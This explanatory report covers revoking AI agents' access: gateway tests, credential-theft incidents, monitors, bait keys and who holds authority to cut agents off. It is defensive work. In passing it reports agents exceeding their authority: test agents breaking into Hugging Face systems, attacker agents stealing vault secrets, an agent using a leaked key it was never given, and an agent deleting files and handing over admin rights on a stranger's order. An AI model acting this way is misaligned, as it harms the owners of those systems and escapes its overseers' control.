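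Even receipts from all the gateways don't prove that a revocation is complete, because a gateway may return a receipt after it has already let a forbidden call through, or the firm may have no record of what happened in the database behind it. Liu, Yu and Zhang compared three rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. The rule that accepted C3 as proof was wrong in seven cases, the rule that accepted C4 was wrong in five, and the rule that required the full condition was wrong in none. The researchers chose the cases and the correct answers themselves, so these counts illustrate the kinds of error without showing how common they are.

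The monitoring program fixes the list of gateways, the expected calls and the observation period before the revocation starts. Once it has recorded a forbidden call, a later receipt cannot change the verdict back to "complete". This rule is worth copying even when people monitor by hand, because an incident team under pressure will be tempted to count a path that closed eventually as one that closed properly.

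### Acknowledged notices and 112 calls that took effect

Liu, Yu and Zhang tested the gap on 16 cloud servers. Keycloak, an open-source login system, sent the revocation notices to two receivers. Each receiver passed them to four gateways, which controlled access to a file store and a database. They replayed 225 calls, each of which would create one harmless file or one database row if a gateway let it through. Receiver A's gateways handled 113 calls and receiver B's handled 112.

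Each of 30 rounds had three phases, and every phase began by ending a real login session in Keycloak, which triggered a revocation:

- With everything working, the gateways refused all 225 calls.
- With a network rule blocking only the connection from receiver B to its gateways, receiver B still acknowledged and stored the notice. Its four gateways accepted all 112 of their calls, and every one took effect. Receiver A's gateways refused theirs.
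- After removal of the network rule, receiver B's gateways caught up, and all 225 calls failed again.

Over the 30 rounds, 3,360 forbidden calls took effect. The files and rows were counted in the file store and the database, so the result does not depend on the gateways' own reports. The recovery phase rules out broken gateways as the explanation. A second set of 16 servers gave exactly the same numbers.

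The test shows that a login system can correctly record a notice as delivered while half the gateways continue to carry out forbidden calls. The figure of 112 out of 225, or 49.78%, does not measure how often revocations fail, because it results from the decision to assign half the gateways to the faulty receiver. If that receiver had been assigned one gateway in eight, the figure would have been about an eighth.

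Letting receivers request notices they may have missed fixes only some failures. A receiver that had not yet collected its notice could fetch it later, and its gateway then refused every call. But once a receiver has acknowledged a notice, Keycloak treats it as delivered and no longer holds it for collection. The sender then has no sign of a problem, so a repair has to start from a missing gateway receipt.

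Liu, Yu and Zhang also compared ten ways of spreading revocations, this time only in simulation, with 1,000 gateways. One method sends notices and lets gateways repair gaps from other sources. When a fifth of the notices were lost, it allowed 0.9 forbidden calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways fetched a shared log at intervals. When half were lost, it still allowed only 1.7, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, which exceeded the preset limit of 8.1. Heartbeat credentials, which lapse within 41 seconds in Deochake's example, failed in their simulated version partly because a lapse leaves no positive record of the revocation. A firm that relies on any kind of expiry has to send probes to find out whether it worked.

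### The test with a live agent

A language model may respond to a refusal by trying another tool or giving up, which replayed calls cannot do. For a more realistic test, Liu, Yu and Zhang used the unmodified agent from MCPMark, a public benchmark of tasks with MCP tools. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and worked on ten tasks involving files or databases. In the main comparison, it attempted each task twice with working revocation and twice with the fault.

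The test interrupted the agent after its first tool call finished but before the agent saw the result. The test then revoked the permission, waited until both receivers confirmed the notice, and let the agent continue.

| | Working revocation | Notice stored but not passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs in which the agent made further calls | 17 | 18 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls accepted | 0 | 344 |
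| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

With working revocation, the agent made fewer than two further calls per run on average before it stopped trying. With the fault, it made about 17 calls per run, and 16 of the 20 runs changed something. There were 145 changes in total, 66 in files and 79 in databases.

The 344 calls and the 31 aren't comparable as rates of attempted misuse, because the refusals changed what the agent did next. The share of calls accepted can be compared, and it was none in one condition and all in the other. In three runs with working revocation, the agent made no further calls, so those runs give no evidence that the gateways would have refused one. Liu, Yu and Zhang rightly count those runs separately.

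The agent also completed only four tasks by the benchmark's criteria across 60 runs, 20 of which involved no revocation. A more capable agent might have done more with the open gateways, or it might have finished sooner and made fewer calls. The evidence comes from one model and ten tasks on a single computer.

The study is also limited because the 16-server tests used one cloud region, one kind of fault and a Keycloak feature that is still experimental, and Liu, Yu and Zhang wrote the software that linked login sessions to agents' permissions. A shorter test with a different policy engine again let 112 of 225 calls through, which makes a fault peculiar to their gateways less likely. None of the tests measured how often the connection behind a receiver fails in real firms. The tests sent the calls only after the gateways had reached the expected state, so they measure how completely access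 ended but not how fast. The verdict "complete" covers only the listed gateways during the observation period.

### How the rate of calls turns a delay into damage

A minute of leftover access matters much more for an agent that updates a thousand records a second than for one that sends one email an hour. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) therefore counts forbidden calls instead of minutes. Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, compares revocation to a problem in processor design, where several cores keep copies of the same data and must learn when a copy is out of date. An agent's token is a copy of an earlier decision, so it can go out of date in the same way.

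If an agent makes v calls per unit of time, the number it makes after revocation is v multiplied by the delay. Parakhin calculates this number for three methods that limit the delay and a fourth that limits the calls directly, then simulates all four. The simulation's unit of time is a "tick" of no fixed length.

| Method | Most calls after revocation | Simulated result at 100 calls per tick |
|---|---|---|
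| Send a notice at once | v × network delay | 500 |
| Check the token at intervals | v × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| Let the token expire | v × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Let the token run out after n calls | n | 50 |

A token in the last row works for a fixed number of calls, here 50, after which the agent must ask for a new one. If somebody has revoked the agent's permission in the meantime, it doesn't get one. The limit holds at any speed, because a faster agent only uses up its 50 calls sooner. This adds one renewal for every n calls, or 2% when n is 50.

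All these results are simulated, and the simulated agent made exactly 100 calls in every tick, so their agreement with the formulas follows almost entirely from arithmetic. In one row the agreement is looser than Parakhin reports. His prediction for interval checks uses a network delay of one tick, but the scenario specifies five. A delay of five would give a limit of 2,800 instead of 2,400. His headline result, that call limits allow 120 times fewer forbidden calls than expiry, is 6,000 divided by 50, and the ratio would change with a different lifetime or call limit.

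Call limits lost their advantage in another scenario, where ten simulated agents at a bank worked much more slowly. Each had an even chance of acting in any tick. On average, notices allowed about 15 forbidden calls, expiry allowed 30, a 60-call limit allowed 32, and interval checks allowed 35. The agents used up their calls so slowly that expiry stopped them slightly sooner than the limit did.

The purchasing agent falls in between. At 20 calls a minute, a 50-call mail token lasts two and a half minutes. In the earlier example, the agent could make 100 calls while the administrator was working and at most 50 afterwards, for a total of at most 150 after the order instead of 1,300. But if the agent made only ten calls a day, the same token would last five days. A token should therefore have both a call limit and a time limit, and stop working when it reaches either one.

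Counting calls also has weaknesses. The limit applies to each credential separately, so an agent with ten sub-agents might have ten allowances. Someone other than the agent has to keep the count, and if a service runs as several copies, the copies have to share that count. Parakhin concedes that his limit covers the number of calls and not their effect, so a hostile agent could save its last 50 calls for the most harmful actions. For the virtual card, a dollar limit is more useful than a limit on minutes or calls.

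### A revocation drill

The firm can learn its own cut-off times before an incident by rehearsing one. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential, and when the firm last did so "for real rather than on paper". Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill for network operators in which an employee withdraws a test agent's permission halfway through a set of harmless changes, with one notification still pending and one update in a queue. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* adds that agents which work as a team need testing as a team. Both are opinion pieces without results, but their advice fits the experiments well. For the purchasing agent, a drill could go as follows:

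1. Freeze the list of access paths, the probe for each one and the time until which someone will watch it. Nobody may drop a path later because it turned out to be difficult.
2. Run every probe once while the agent still has access. A probe that fails now can prove nothing afterwards.
3. Give the agent harmless work that includes a queued message and a task for the sub-agent.
4. Halfway through, order the revocation and note the time. The staff who would handle a real incident should carry it out, using their normal instructions.
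5. Probe each path with the old credential and record every answer with its time.
6. Look for effects in the systems where they would appear. Neither the agent's report nor the revocation tool's status page counts as evidence.
7. Keep watching until the longest-lived token has expired and every scheduled job has had its turn.
8. Report each path as closed, open or unknown.

| Access path | Harmless probe | Where to check for effects | Watch until |
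|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | A one-word request to the model | The provider's usage page | The key has failed steadily for several minutes |
| Mail | A message to a test mailbox | The test mailbox | 60 minutes after the last token was issued |
| Accounts server | Reading a test budget | The accounts system's log | The last token has expired |
| Stock database | A login that reads one test row | The database's login records | The old password fails and old connections are closed |
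| Virtual card | A one-dollar authorization at a shop that has agreed to help | The card issuer's records | The next statements have arrived |
| Sub-agent | A price request to a test supplier, with the sub-agent's own token | The test supplier's mailbox | The sub-agent's last token has expired |
| Nightly job | A test part whose stock is below the reorder level | The queue of outgoing orders | After the 2:10 run |

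One refusal does not prove that a key has stopped working, because other machines running the same service may still accept it. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon sent three to five requests a second until no valid response had come back for several minutes. A 401 or 403 reply normally means that the server rejected the credential or the permission, but a timeout or a 503 may only mean that the server was busy. During the drill, someone should also check that a colleague's credential still works at the same server. If it fails too, there may be an outage, or the administrator may have revoked more than intended.

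The result depends on when the administrator orders the revocation. If the agent renews its mail token every hour and the revocation comes at a random time, the token has 30 minutes left on average, and the drill will typically show a cut-off time of about 35 minutes. Only one drill in twelve would show more than an hour. To find the worst case of 65 minutes, the administrator should revoke the grant just after a renewal. *Optional Traps* (2026) recorded a cut-off time of 303 milliseconds in one automated revocation, but a single fast result is weak evidence for the same reason.

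To measure exposure time, the firm can have the test agent do something forbidden but harmless, such as write to a fictitious barred supplier, without warning the people who are supposed to notice. A drill that starts with an order cannot measure this, because everyone already knows something is wrong. The firm should still tell one senior person about the test, who can call it off if staff begin to shut down other systems.

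Some paths will stay uncertain. The card issuer may not say whether a pending charge can still arrive, or a supplier may not answer. As in the protocol of Zhu and Wang, missing evidence should never count as success, however long the firm has waited. The simplest way to report completeness is as a range. If by evening five of the purchasing agent's seven paths are closed, the database still accepts the old password and the nightly job has not yet run, completeness is at least five out of seven and at most six out of seven. The agent's cut-off time is not yet known, and someone has to check the order queue after 2:10.

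## What recorded incidents show about the speed of revocation

Real incidents also provide some of these intervals, though less precisely than drills do. A company that has lost control of a credential often publishes a notice with a few dates, such as when the misuse began, when staff noticed it and when they revoked the credential.

In the cases below, attackers used stolen or leaked credentials. Several of these came from AI agents that had done nothing wrong. The cases are still relevant to revoking a faulty agent's access because a resource server checks only the credential, so the issuer has to revoke it in the same way whether a thief or a faulty agent is using it.

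### Drift: twelve days to notice, one day to revoke

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to each company's Salesforce account, where many firms keep their customer records. In August 2025, thieves used these tokens against more than 700 companies, by Okta's count.

Intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Google found that the thieves took customer data from 8 August until at least 18 August (Krebs on Security, 2025). On 20 August Salesloft announced, "Today, we detected a security issue in the Drift application." In that announcement it also said it had revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce,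 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*.

So the thieves had twelve days before Salesloft detected the theft, and if Salesloft's notice is accurate, it revoked the Salesforce tokens that same day. These dates don't show when the tokens stopped working. The last known theft came two days before the revocation, perhaps because the thieves already had what they wanted, and if nobody tries to use a token, there is no record of when it stopped working.

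The thieves may also have held the tokens for some time before using them. If they stole the tokens by the end of June, at least 39 days passed before the first known misuse. Tokens that expired after 30 days unless the customer approved Drift again would have stopped working by then.

Salesloft's announcement covered only the connections to Salesforce. On 9 August the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to get into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*. Google's report on the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), confirmed this on 28 August and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. Google revoked the email tokens and switched off the connection.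 The wider warning came eight days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked, although a list of Drift's connections would have been enough to revoke them all as a precaution.

Customers also had to wait for an explanation. Salesloft's first notice asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but did not tell them that thieves already had those tokens. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, learned of the misuse from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August. The thieves had copied its data between 12 and 17 August, according to The Record. Cloudflare searched the copied data and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them.

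Revoking Drift's tokens had no effect on those 104 credentials, which came from another issuer. Okta describes 20 to 23 August as a three-day gap and blames the lack of any standard way for one organisation to signal a revocation to another. Okta sells products for this purpose, and its explanation only partly fits the incident. Salesloft could cut the Salesforce connections without its customers' help. Cloudflare needed to know that its data had been stolen so that it could start searching the data for secrets, and a signal that only reported the end of its Drift connection would not have told it about the theft.

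### The two-month gap at Vercel

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other companies, disclosed in April 2026 that an intruder had reached its internal systems through an employee's Google Workspace account. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the employee had apparently signed up for a Context.ai office product whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications, and had granted it "Allow All" permissions.

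Commentators often put the delay in the Vercel breach at two months. *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, at first gave 22 months. On 21 April Trend Micro corrected this to about two months, counting from a malware infection at Context.ai in February to Vercel's disclosure on 19 April. Verik Editorial's *The Revocation Horizon* calls the two months the "observable revocation gap", which it defines as the time from when the credential was compromised until it stopped working.

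The companies' notices don't support either end of that interval. The February date comes from Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai*, which identified the infection of a Context.ai employee as the likely origin of the attack. But Context.ai believes the intruder took its users' tokens later, during a break-in to its cloud servers that the company found and stopped in March.

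Both companies published notices on 19 April, but neither stated when the stolen token stopped working, which could have been before or after that day. Trend Micro lists March as the confirmed month of the intruder's first use of the token, but neither notice dates that use. Another possible end point is 27 March, when Google removed Context.ai's browser extension from its store, according to Securonix's *Vercel April 2026 security breach* (2026). However, removing an extension from a store does not by itself revoke a token.

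The notices also allow for a shorter interval. If the intruder took the token in March, Context.ai learned of the probable theft 19 to 49 days later, on 19 April. That whole interval was a delay in noticing the theft. There is no known order to revoke the token during that time, so the interval doesn't show how fast revocation worked.

In March, Context.ai seems to have missed a chance to revoke the tokens its consumer product used to access users' accounts. It hired investigators, closed the servers and retired the whole product, but its statement does not mention revoking the tokens. Closing a server does not disable a stolen copy of a token. Because the retired product's agents no longer needed any of the tokens, Context.ai could have revoked them all without knowing which ones the intruder had.

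Verik compares the two months with Deochake's heartbeat credentials, which expire soon after their parent stops. These would not have helped while nobody suspected anything, but they might have helped from March onwards if the heartbeats had come from the servers that Context.ai shut down. The stolen token would then have expired when the product shut down, unless the intruder had also taken the heartbeat key.

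One Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had warned him about a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before the disclosure. He said the key had never existed outside Vercel, so the warning may have been an early sign of the incident. Trend Micro rightly treats this as a single person's report and not as proof that Vercel knew. Such a warning is still worth acting on at once, because the recipient can revoke the key before anyone knows how it leaked.

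After 19 April, Vercel's customers had to do much of the work. The intruder had read environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, which can include database passwords and API keys for other services. Vercel could shut the intruder out of its own systems but could not revoke credentials that other companies had issued. Vercel (2026) warned that deleting a project was not enough, because the exposed secrets might still give access to other systems, and told customers to replace the secrets first. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a customer with 50 projects might have to check as many as 1,500.

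Within four days, Vercel had found a small number of additional compromised accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October, 180 days after its first notice. All remedial work had ended by then, but the intruder may have lost access much earlier. According to TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed*, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the intruder had been active beyond Context.ai, so the Context.ai token may not have been the only source of access.

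### Three weeks with a stolen model key

In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key for publicly available models from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The attacker took the key from a server on which a researcher was running agents and used it for about three weeks. METR (2026) puts the value of the credits used at approximately 600,000 dollars. The model developer had given METR the credits for free.

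Several things hid the misuse. METR often runs large evaluations, so heavy use and strange error messages did not alarm anyone. Not all users could see on its dashboard which requests had exceeded the rate limit. No bill arrived, and at the time METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

Once staff realised that the extra use was not from an evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's server. METR says it then immediately revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the server and replaced every credential on it. If METR had only deleted the API key, the attacker could still have logged in to the server, because they had added their own login key.

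METR gives no exact dates, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the three weeks went to noticing the problem and how much to revocation, but its account suggests that noticing took nearly all of it. Spread evenly over 21 days, 600,000 dollars comes to about 28,600 dollars a day, or 1,200 dollars an hour. At that rate, noticing the problem a day sooner would have saved more than instant revocation, because the revocation probably took far less than a day.

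An alert set at $10,000 of unexpected use would have gone off after eight or nine hours. But METR would first have had to estimate the expected use of a key on its general account, where large evaluations are normal. This estimate would be easier if each agent had its own key or identifier, because a small project should have a small bill. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and begun monitoring its keys for unusual use.

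A smaller team of three developers in Mexico lost money faster, according to a Reddit post by one of them that Maruccia relays in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. By the developer's own figures, someone used the team's key for Google's Gemini models on 11 and 12 February 2026 and ran up about 82,000 dollars, roughly 455 times the usual monthly bill. At the average rate over those two days, a hard limit of 1,800 dollars, ten times the usual monthly bill, would have stopped the spending after about an hour.

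### Five minutes from a search to a key vault

Attackers can also use AI agents to steal data. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which language models carry out security tests. Their agents searched GitHub for OAuth application secrets, the passwords applications use to identify themselves. In one case, according to Help Net Security, an agent found such a secret, logged in as the application, and began taking data from the victim's key vault, a store for passwords, keys and certificates, five minutes after starting its search.

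The five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average, according to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026). Some other intrusions took longer, going from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to an FBI alert on the same framework.

The five minutes start with the search, and the secret may have been public for months or years before that. The figure measures how quickly a thief can act on a leaked credential, while METR's three weeks measure how long a thief went on using one. The two cases also need different responses. Stopping the misuse of a model key after a week still saves the credits for the second and third weeks. If a thief has copied a secret from a vault, the thief still has it after losing access, and the owner has to replace it separately.

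In the earlier example, the purchasing firm's manager took 12 minutes to notice the problem. An agent as fast as this one would have reached the vault by then. The firm has a better chance of intervening when the secret first becomes public. GitHub automatically scans public repositories, including their old versions, for credentials and alerts the owners. An owner who wants to act on such an alert within minutes probably has to let software revoke the credential.

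The attackers' agent also recovered quickly from errors. Some of its requests to the key vault failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, and about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one. In the MCPMark test by Liu, Yu and Zhang, an agent whose calls were refused usually stopped after a call or two. Defenders shouldn't count on an agent stopping, especially when an attacker has chosen the agent and its instructions.

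Rauch strongly suspected that AI had helped the intruder at Vercel too, because the intruder moved so quickly and knew the company's systems so well. That is weak evidence, since a skilled person using ordinary scripts can also be fast.

### The dates side by side

The table gives the dates from these accounts. A cell is empty where they give no time.

| Credential | Granted or stolen | First known misuse | Noticed | Revoked | Last known misuse | What stayed open |
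|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Stolen March 2025 or later | 8 August 2025 | 20 August | 20 August | 18 August or later | Secrets in the copied data |
| Drift's tokens for Google mailboxes | Stolen March 2025 or later | 9 August 2025 | Confirmed 28 August | | | |
| 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the copied data | Stolen 12–17 August 2025 | None seen | After the notice of 23 August | After the notice of 23 August | None seen | |
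| Context.ai's token for a Vercel employee's account | Granted June 2025 or later; probably stolen March 2026 | | Context.ai: 19 April 2026 | | | Customers' exposed secrets, until someone replaced them |
| METR's model key | Stolen March 2026 | March 2026 | | Immediately after METR noticed | About three weeks after the first | The attacker's own login, until METR stopped the server |
| A small team's Gemini key | | 11–12 February 2026 | | | About two days after the first | |
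| The application secret in Microsoft's case | | Within five minutes of the search | | | | Any secrets the agent copied from the vault |

Only two incidents, Drift at Salesforce and METR, are documented in enough detail to show how long detection and revocation each took. In both, the owner took much longer to notice the misuse than to revoke the credential. Shorter-lived tokens would have made little difference in thefts like these. If Drift's access tokens lasted an hour, shortening that to five minutes would have cut at most 55 minutes, or about 0.3%, from the twelve-day incident.

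Once a theft was noticed, much of the delay came from finding out what else the thief had. Larsen and colleagues confirmed the theft of Drift's email tokens eight days after Salesloft had revoked its Salesforce tokens, and Vercel was still finding compromised accounts several days into its investigation. An owner can disable a known credential within minutes, but credentials not yet linked to the incident keep working. Making an inventory of credentials beforehand would shorten this delay, as would revoking everything the compromised system held without waiting for proof of theft.

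None of the seven rows has a measured cut-off time. The services that received the requests could normally work one out from their logs, if they kept them long enough. Trend Micro notes that Google Workspace keeps its OAuth audit logs for six months by default on many subscriptions, so if a theft went unnoticed for longer than that, the earliest records of it could be gone.

### How the sample is biased

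Companies usually disclose security failures because customers have lost data or may be at risk. A firm that revokes a leaked key within ten minutes, before anyone has used it, has little reason to announce it, so the published delays are probably longer than usual. METR's report includes a partial exception. In May 2026, after a tip that attackers were targeting it, METR shut down nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. It found no sign that the attackers had obtained anything private. Thefts that nobody has noticed are also missing from the published record, and including them would raise the average delay.

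Most of the dates come from the companies involved, which have an interest in appearing to respond quickly and can do so by giving a later date for their discovery. They may also have a legal reason to give a later date, because the European Union's data protection law gives a company 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it. There is no evidence that any of these companies changed a date, but the claims of same-day discovery and revocation are their own. Much of the commentary comes from firms that sell security products, which have a reason to pick dramatic cases.

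The twelve days at Salesloft and the three weeks at METR are a poor guide to how long a firm would take to notice a faulty agent, because theft also differs from misbehaviour by an agent. A thief tries to pass for the legitimate user and may use a credential that its owner has forgotten. A faulty agent doesn't necessarily hide, so a principal who reads its orders might notice the fault within hours. But the principal expects the agent to be busy, and a wrong order for spare parts looks much like any other.

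The time it takes to revoke a stolen credential is a better guide to how long revoking an agent's credential would take, because the issuer and the resource server do the same work in both cases. But cutting off an agent with several access paths could still take longer than revoking one stolen token.

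## What cutting an agent off costs, and who must be able to do it

Revoking a stolen token usually causes its owner little disruption, because nobody needs the thief's access, but revoking an agent's access also stops work that the firm wants done. If the purchasing manager closes all seven paths because of one bad email, the workshop may run out of spare parts. She therefore needs milder options and needs to know who can carry out each one.

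### Five possible responses

| Response | What stops | What breaks | Can the firm restore it? | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the permissions | One kind of action, such as placing orders | Tasks that need that action | Easily, by granting the permission again | The fault is limited, or nobody is sure there is one |
| Suspend the agent | All new actions, on systems that apply the suspension | All its work, including anything with a deadline | Fairly easily, after someone checks its open tasks | Someone needs time to investigate |
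| Revoke one path | Actions through that path | Tasks that combine it with another path | With a new credential or a new approval | One credential has leaked, or one tool is faulty |
| Revoke all paths | Everything the agent can do through known paths | All its work and any service that relies on it | Slowly, one path at a time | The agent is doing harm in several places, or nobody knows where |
| Revoke every agent of a type | The same, for all agents with a shared model, tool or set of instructions | Work in many teams or firms at once | Slowly, and best done in stages | The agents probably share the fault |

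Suspending the virtual card is easier to undo than revoking it, because many issuers let a customer unfreeze a frozen card, whereas a cancelled card has to be replaced. But even a suspension can cause problems when it ends. After a two-day suspension, the purchasing agent might accept an offer that has lapsed or reorder parts that a colleague has already bought, so someone should clear its open tasks before it resumes.

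Cutting an agent off partway through a purchase can leave the purchase half finished. Suppose the agent has reserved 1,200 dollars of the budget and a supplier has accepted the order, but the agent has not yet paid or entered the invoice. If the administrator revokes all of the agent's access, the supplier waits for its money, and a colleague who sees no invoice may order the same parts again. It is better to revoke the agent's permission to start purchases, then have a person finish or cancel the open ones.

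*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, compares this problem with shutting down a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent. US workplace law therefore lets operations stop "in a safe and orderly manner", even when a court orders the halt because of imminent danger. As with the nightly job, though, the firm should first block any path through which the agent is doing serious harm.

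Other services may rely on the agent without its owner knowing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, describes a procurement agent whose outputs other agents gradually come to trust. If the firm cuts it off, the other agents may fail visibly or, worse, keep using its last budget figures. The inventory should therefore list who uses the agent's results and which person can take over its urgent work.

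Cutting off every agent at once stops many that have done nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts. Any agent that ran on them lost its model. A firm that can't sort its agents by model, version and tool would likewise have to cut them all off.

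Anthropic restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, after training a filter against a known way around the models' safeguards. Perez finds that current rules on stopping AI barely cover how to restart it. A firm can similarly have someone confirm that the fault is gone, then issue new credentials with narrow permissions and widen those permissions gradually.

### Manual and automatic triggers

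People often fail to stop something even when they easily can. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, according to figures that Perez cites. An administrator may likewise hesitate to revoke an agent's access if she knows that doing so will interrupt the whole workshop, or she may be asleep when the access needs to be revoked.

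Software can restrict an agent without waiting for a person to decide. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and using monitoring that can trigger alerts or pauses. In research by Dhodapkar and Pishori that Perez cites, a monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

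A high detection rate does not by itself justify stopping an agent automatically, because false alarms can still outnumber correct ones. Suppose a firm's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month, of which ten go wrong. A monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the harmless tasks, which is about 100. Only 9 of its roughly 109 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

Whether software should act on such an alarm without waiting for a person depends on the cost of being wrong. An automatic response is worthwhile on average if

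p × H > (1 − p) × C, that is, if p > C / (C + H)

- p is the probability that the alarm is correct.
- H is the harm prevented by acting at once instead of waiting for a person.
- C is the cost of interrupting an agent that was working properly.

If a faulty agent wastes 100 dollars a minute and a person takes 15 minutes to respond, the loss before they respond (H) is 1,500 dollars. Suppose that wrongly narrowing the agent's permissions costs 50 dollars of staff time, and wrongly revoking all its access paths costs 3,000 dollars because someone has to set them up again. Narrowing is then worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is correct (p) is above about 3%, and full revocation only if p is above 67%. If 8% of alarms are correct, the software should narrow the permissions at once and leave full revocation to a person.

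### The bait-credential experiment

A firm can get a more reliable alarm by planting a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *Optional Traps* tested this on a mock service whose debugging page had previously leaked a real key. The page now served a fake key, and if a client used it, a gateway blocked that client for 15 minutes.

In one run on 14 November 2026, five attacking agents and one legitimate agent used the service. Three attackers tried the fake key and lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it. The gateway then refused 58 further requests from them, while the other two attackers and the legitimate agent kept their access. Because the gateway blocked each attacker the first time it used the key, these times mainly reflect how long the agents took to try it, not how quickly the gateway cut them off.

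In another run, the gateway blocked the legitimate agent. The agent's instructions contained the correct key, but it opened the debugging page and used the key it found there instead. A person with a working key would have little reason to do this, so bait may be a less reliable alarm for AI agents than for people. The 15-minute limit reduces the harm from such a mistake, but it may also let a real attacker back in unless someone follows up on the alarm.

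There is too little evidence to estimate an error rate. Three runs included a legitimate agent controlled by a language model. One of these agents took the bait, one saw it and left it alone, and one ran out of time. No run was repeated, and all of them used a single mock service and small models of 4 or 9.7 billion parameters. The attackers in the run with the three revocations sent all 90 of their data requests to a wrong address, so they would have failed even without any defence.

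A larger part of the study, with 60 sessions, suggests that a fake key is no substitute for fixing the leak. An attacking agent stole the data in all 20 sessions with the leak and in none of the 20 where the leak had been closed. Adding the fake key couldn't reduce the thefts any further, but it identified and blocked the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions.

### Who can cut off what

| Party | What it can cut off | What it cannot reach |
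|---|---|---|
| User | Connections she approved herself | The employer's service accounts |
| Employer | Its own accounts, databases and payment cards | Employees' private accounts and agents run by other companies |
| Agent vendor | The agent's program and the tokens the vendor stores | Credentials held elsewhere, including those of sub-agents at other companies |
| Identity provider | New logins to the applications connected to it | Fixed keys, local passwords and, often, tokens already issued |
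| Tool provider | All use of its own service | Every other service |
| Model developer | The agent's use of its models | Jobs that run without the model, and agents that switch to another model |

In some deployments, none of these parties can cut off all access. Suppose an employee connects a vendor's assistant to her work mail and, with her own password, to her personal shopping account. The assistant then uses a translation agent at another company, which gets its own token to access a customer's files.

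The employer and its identity provider can cut off the assistant's access to the work mail but not to the shopping account. The employee can cut off both, but she has no control over the translation agent. The vendor can stop the assistant and delete its stored tokens, but the translation agent would keep running. The shop can block only its own account, and the model developer can't stop the translation agent if it runs on a competitor's model. Several of them, along with the customer or the translation company, would have to act to close every path, and they would first have to find out about one another.

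The same division appeared in a real incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. It could defend its own systems but could not stop the agents themselves. OpenAI could, but it did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days later.

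Perez also had two language models classify reports from a public database of AI incidents. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. In 632 incidents a stop was possible but didn't happen, and in 506 of these the missing element was legal authority. That figure reflects deepfakes more than agents, because he classified all harmful content on platforms as a legal gap. In the incidents involving agents, about a tenth of the total, the technical means were usually missing. The database collects things that went wrong, so it leaves out many successful stops.

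A firm can close part of this gap by naming one person who may order a complete cut-off and, for every path, someone who can carry out that order at any hour. It can also require its vendors by contract to respond. California's refinery rules, which offer a model for dividing the authority, let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

### Abuse of the power to revoke

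People can abuse the power to stop an agent. In a case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. Without checking who he was, the agent complied, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights. Revocation orders should therefore go to the credential issuers, who can verify the sender, and never depend on the agent to judge whether a chat message is genuine.

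The system that carries out revocations is a target too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that attackers had built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. An intruder in a firm's revocation console could similarly stop every agent before an important deadline, or restore one that the firm had just cut off.

Vendors can misuse the power to cut agents off without breaking in. During a dispute over fees, a vendor could suspend a customer's agents halfway through the month's orders. Blycha and colleagues suggest that the parties agree in advance on what triggers a revocation and on any notice period, and that they narrow an agent's scope instead of ending its authority when ending it would cause heavy losses. Notice makes sense in a dispute over money, but an agent doing damage should be cut off without it.

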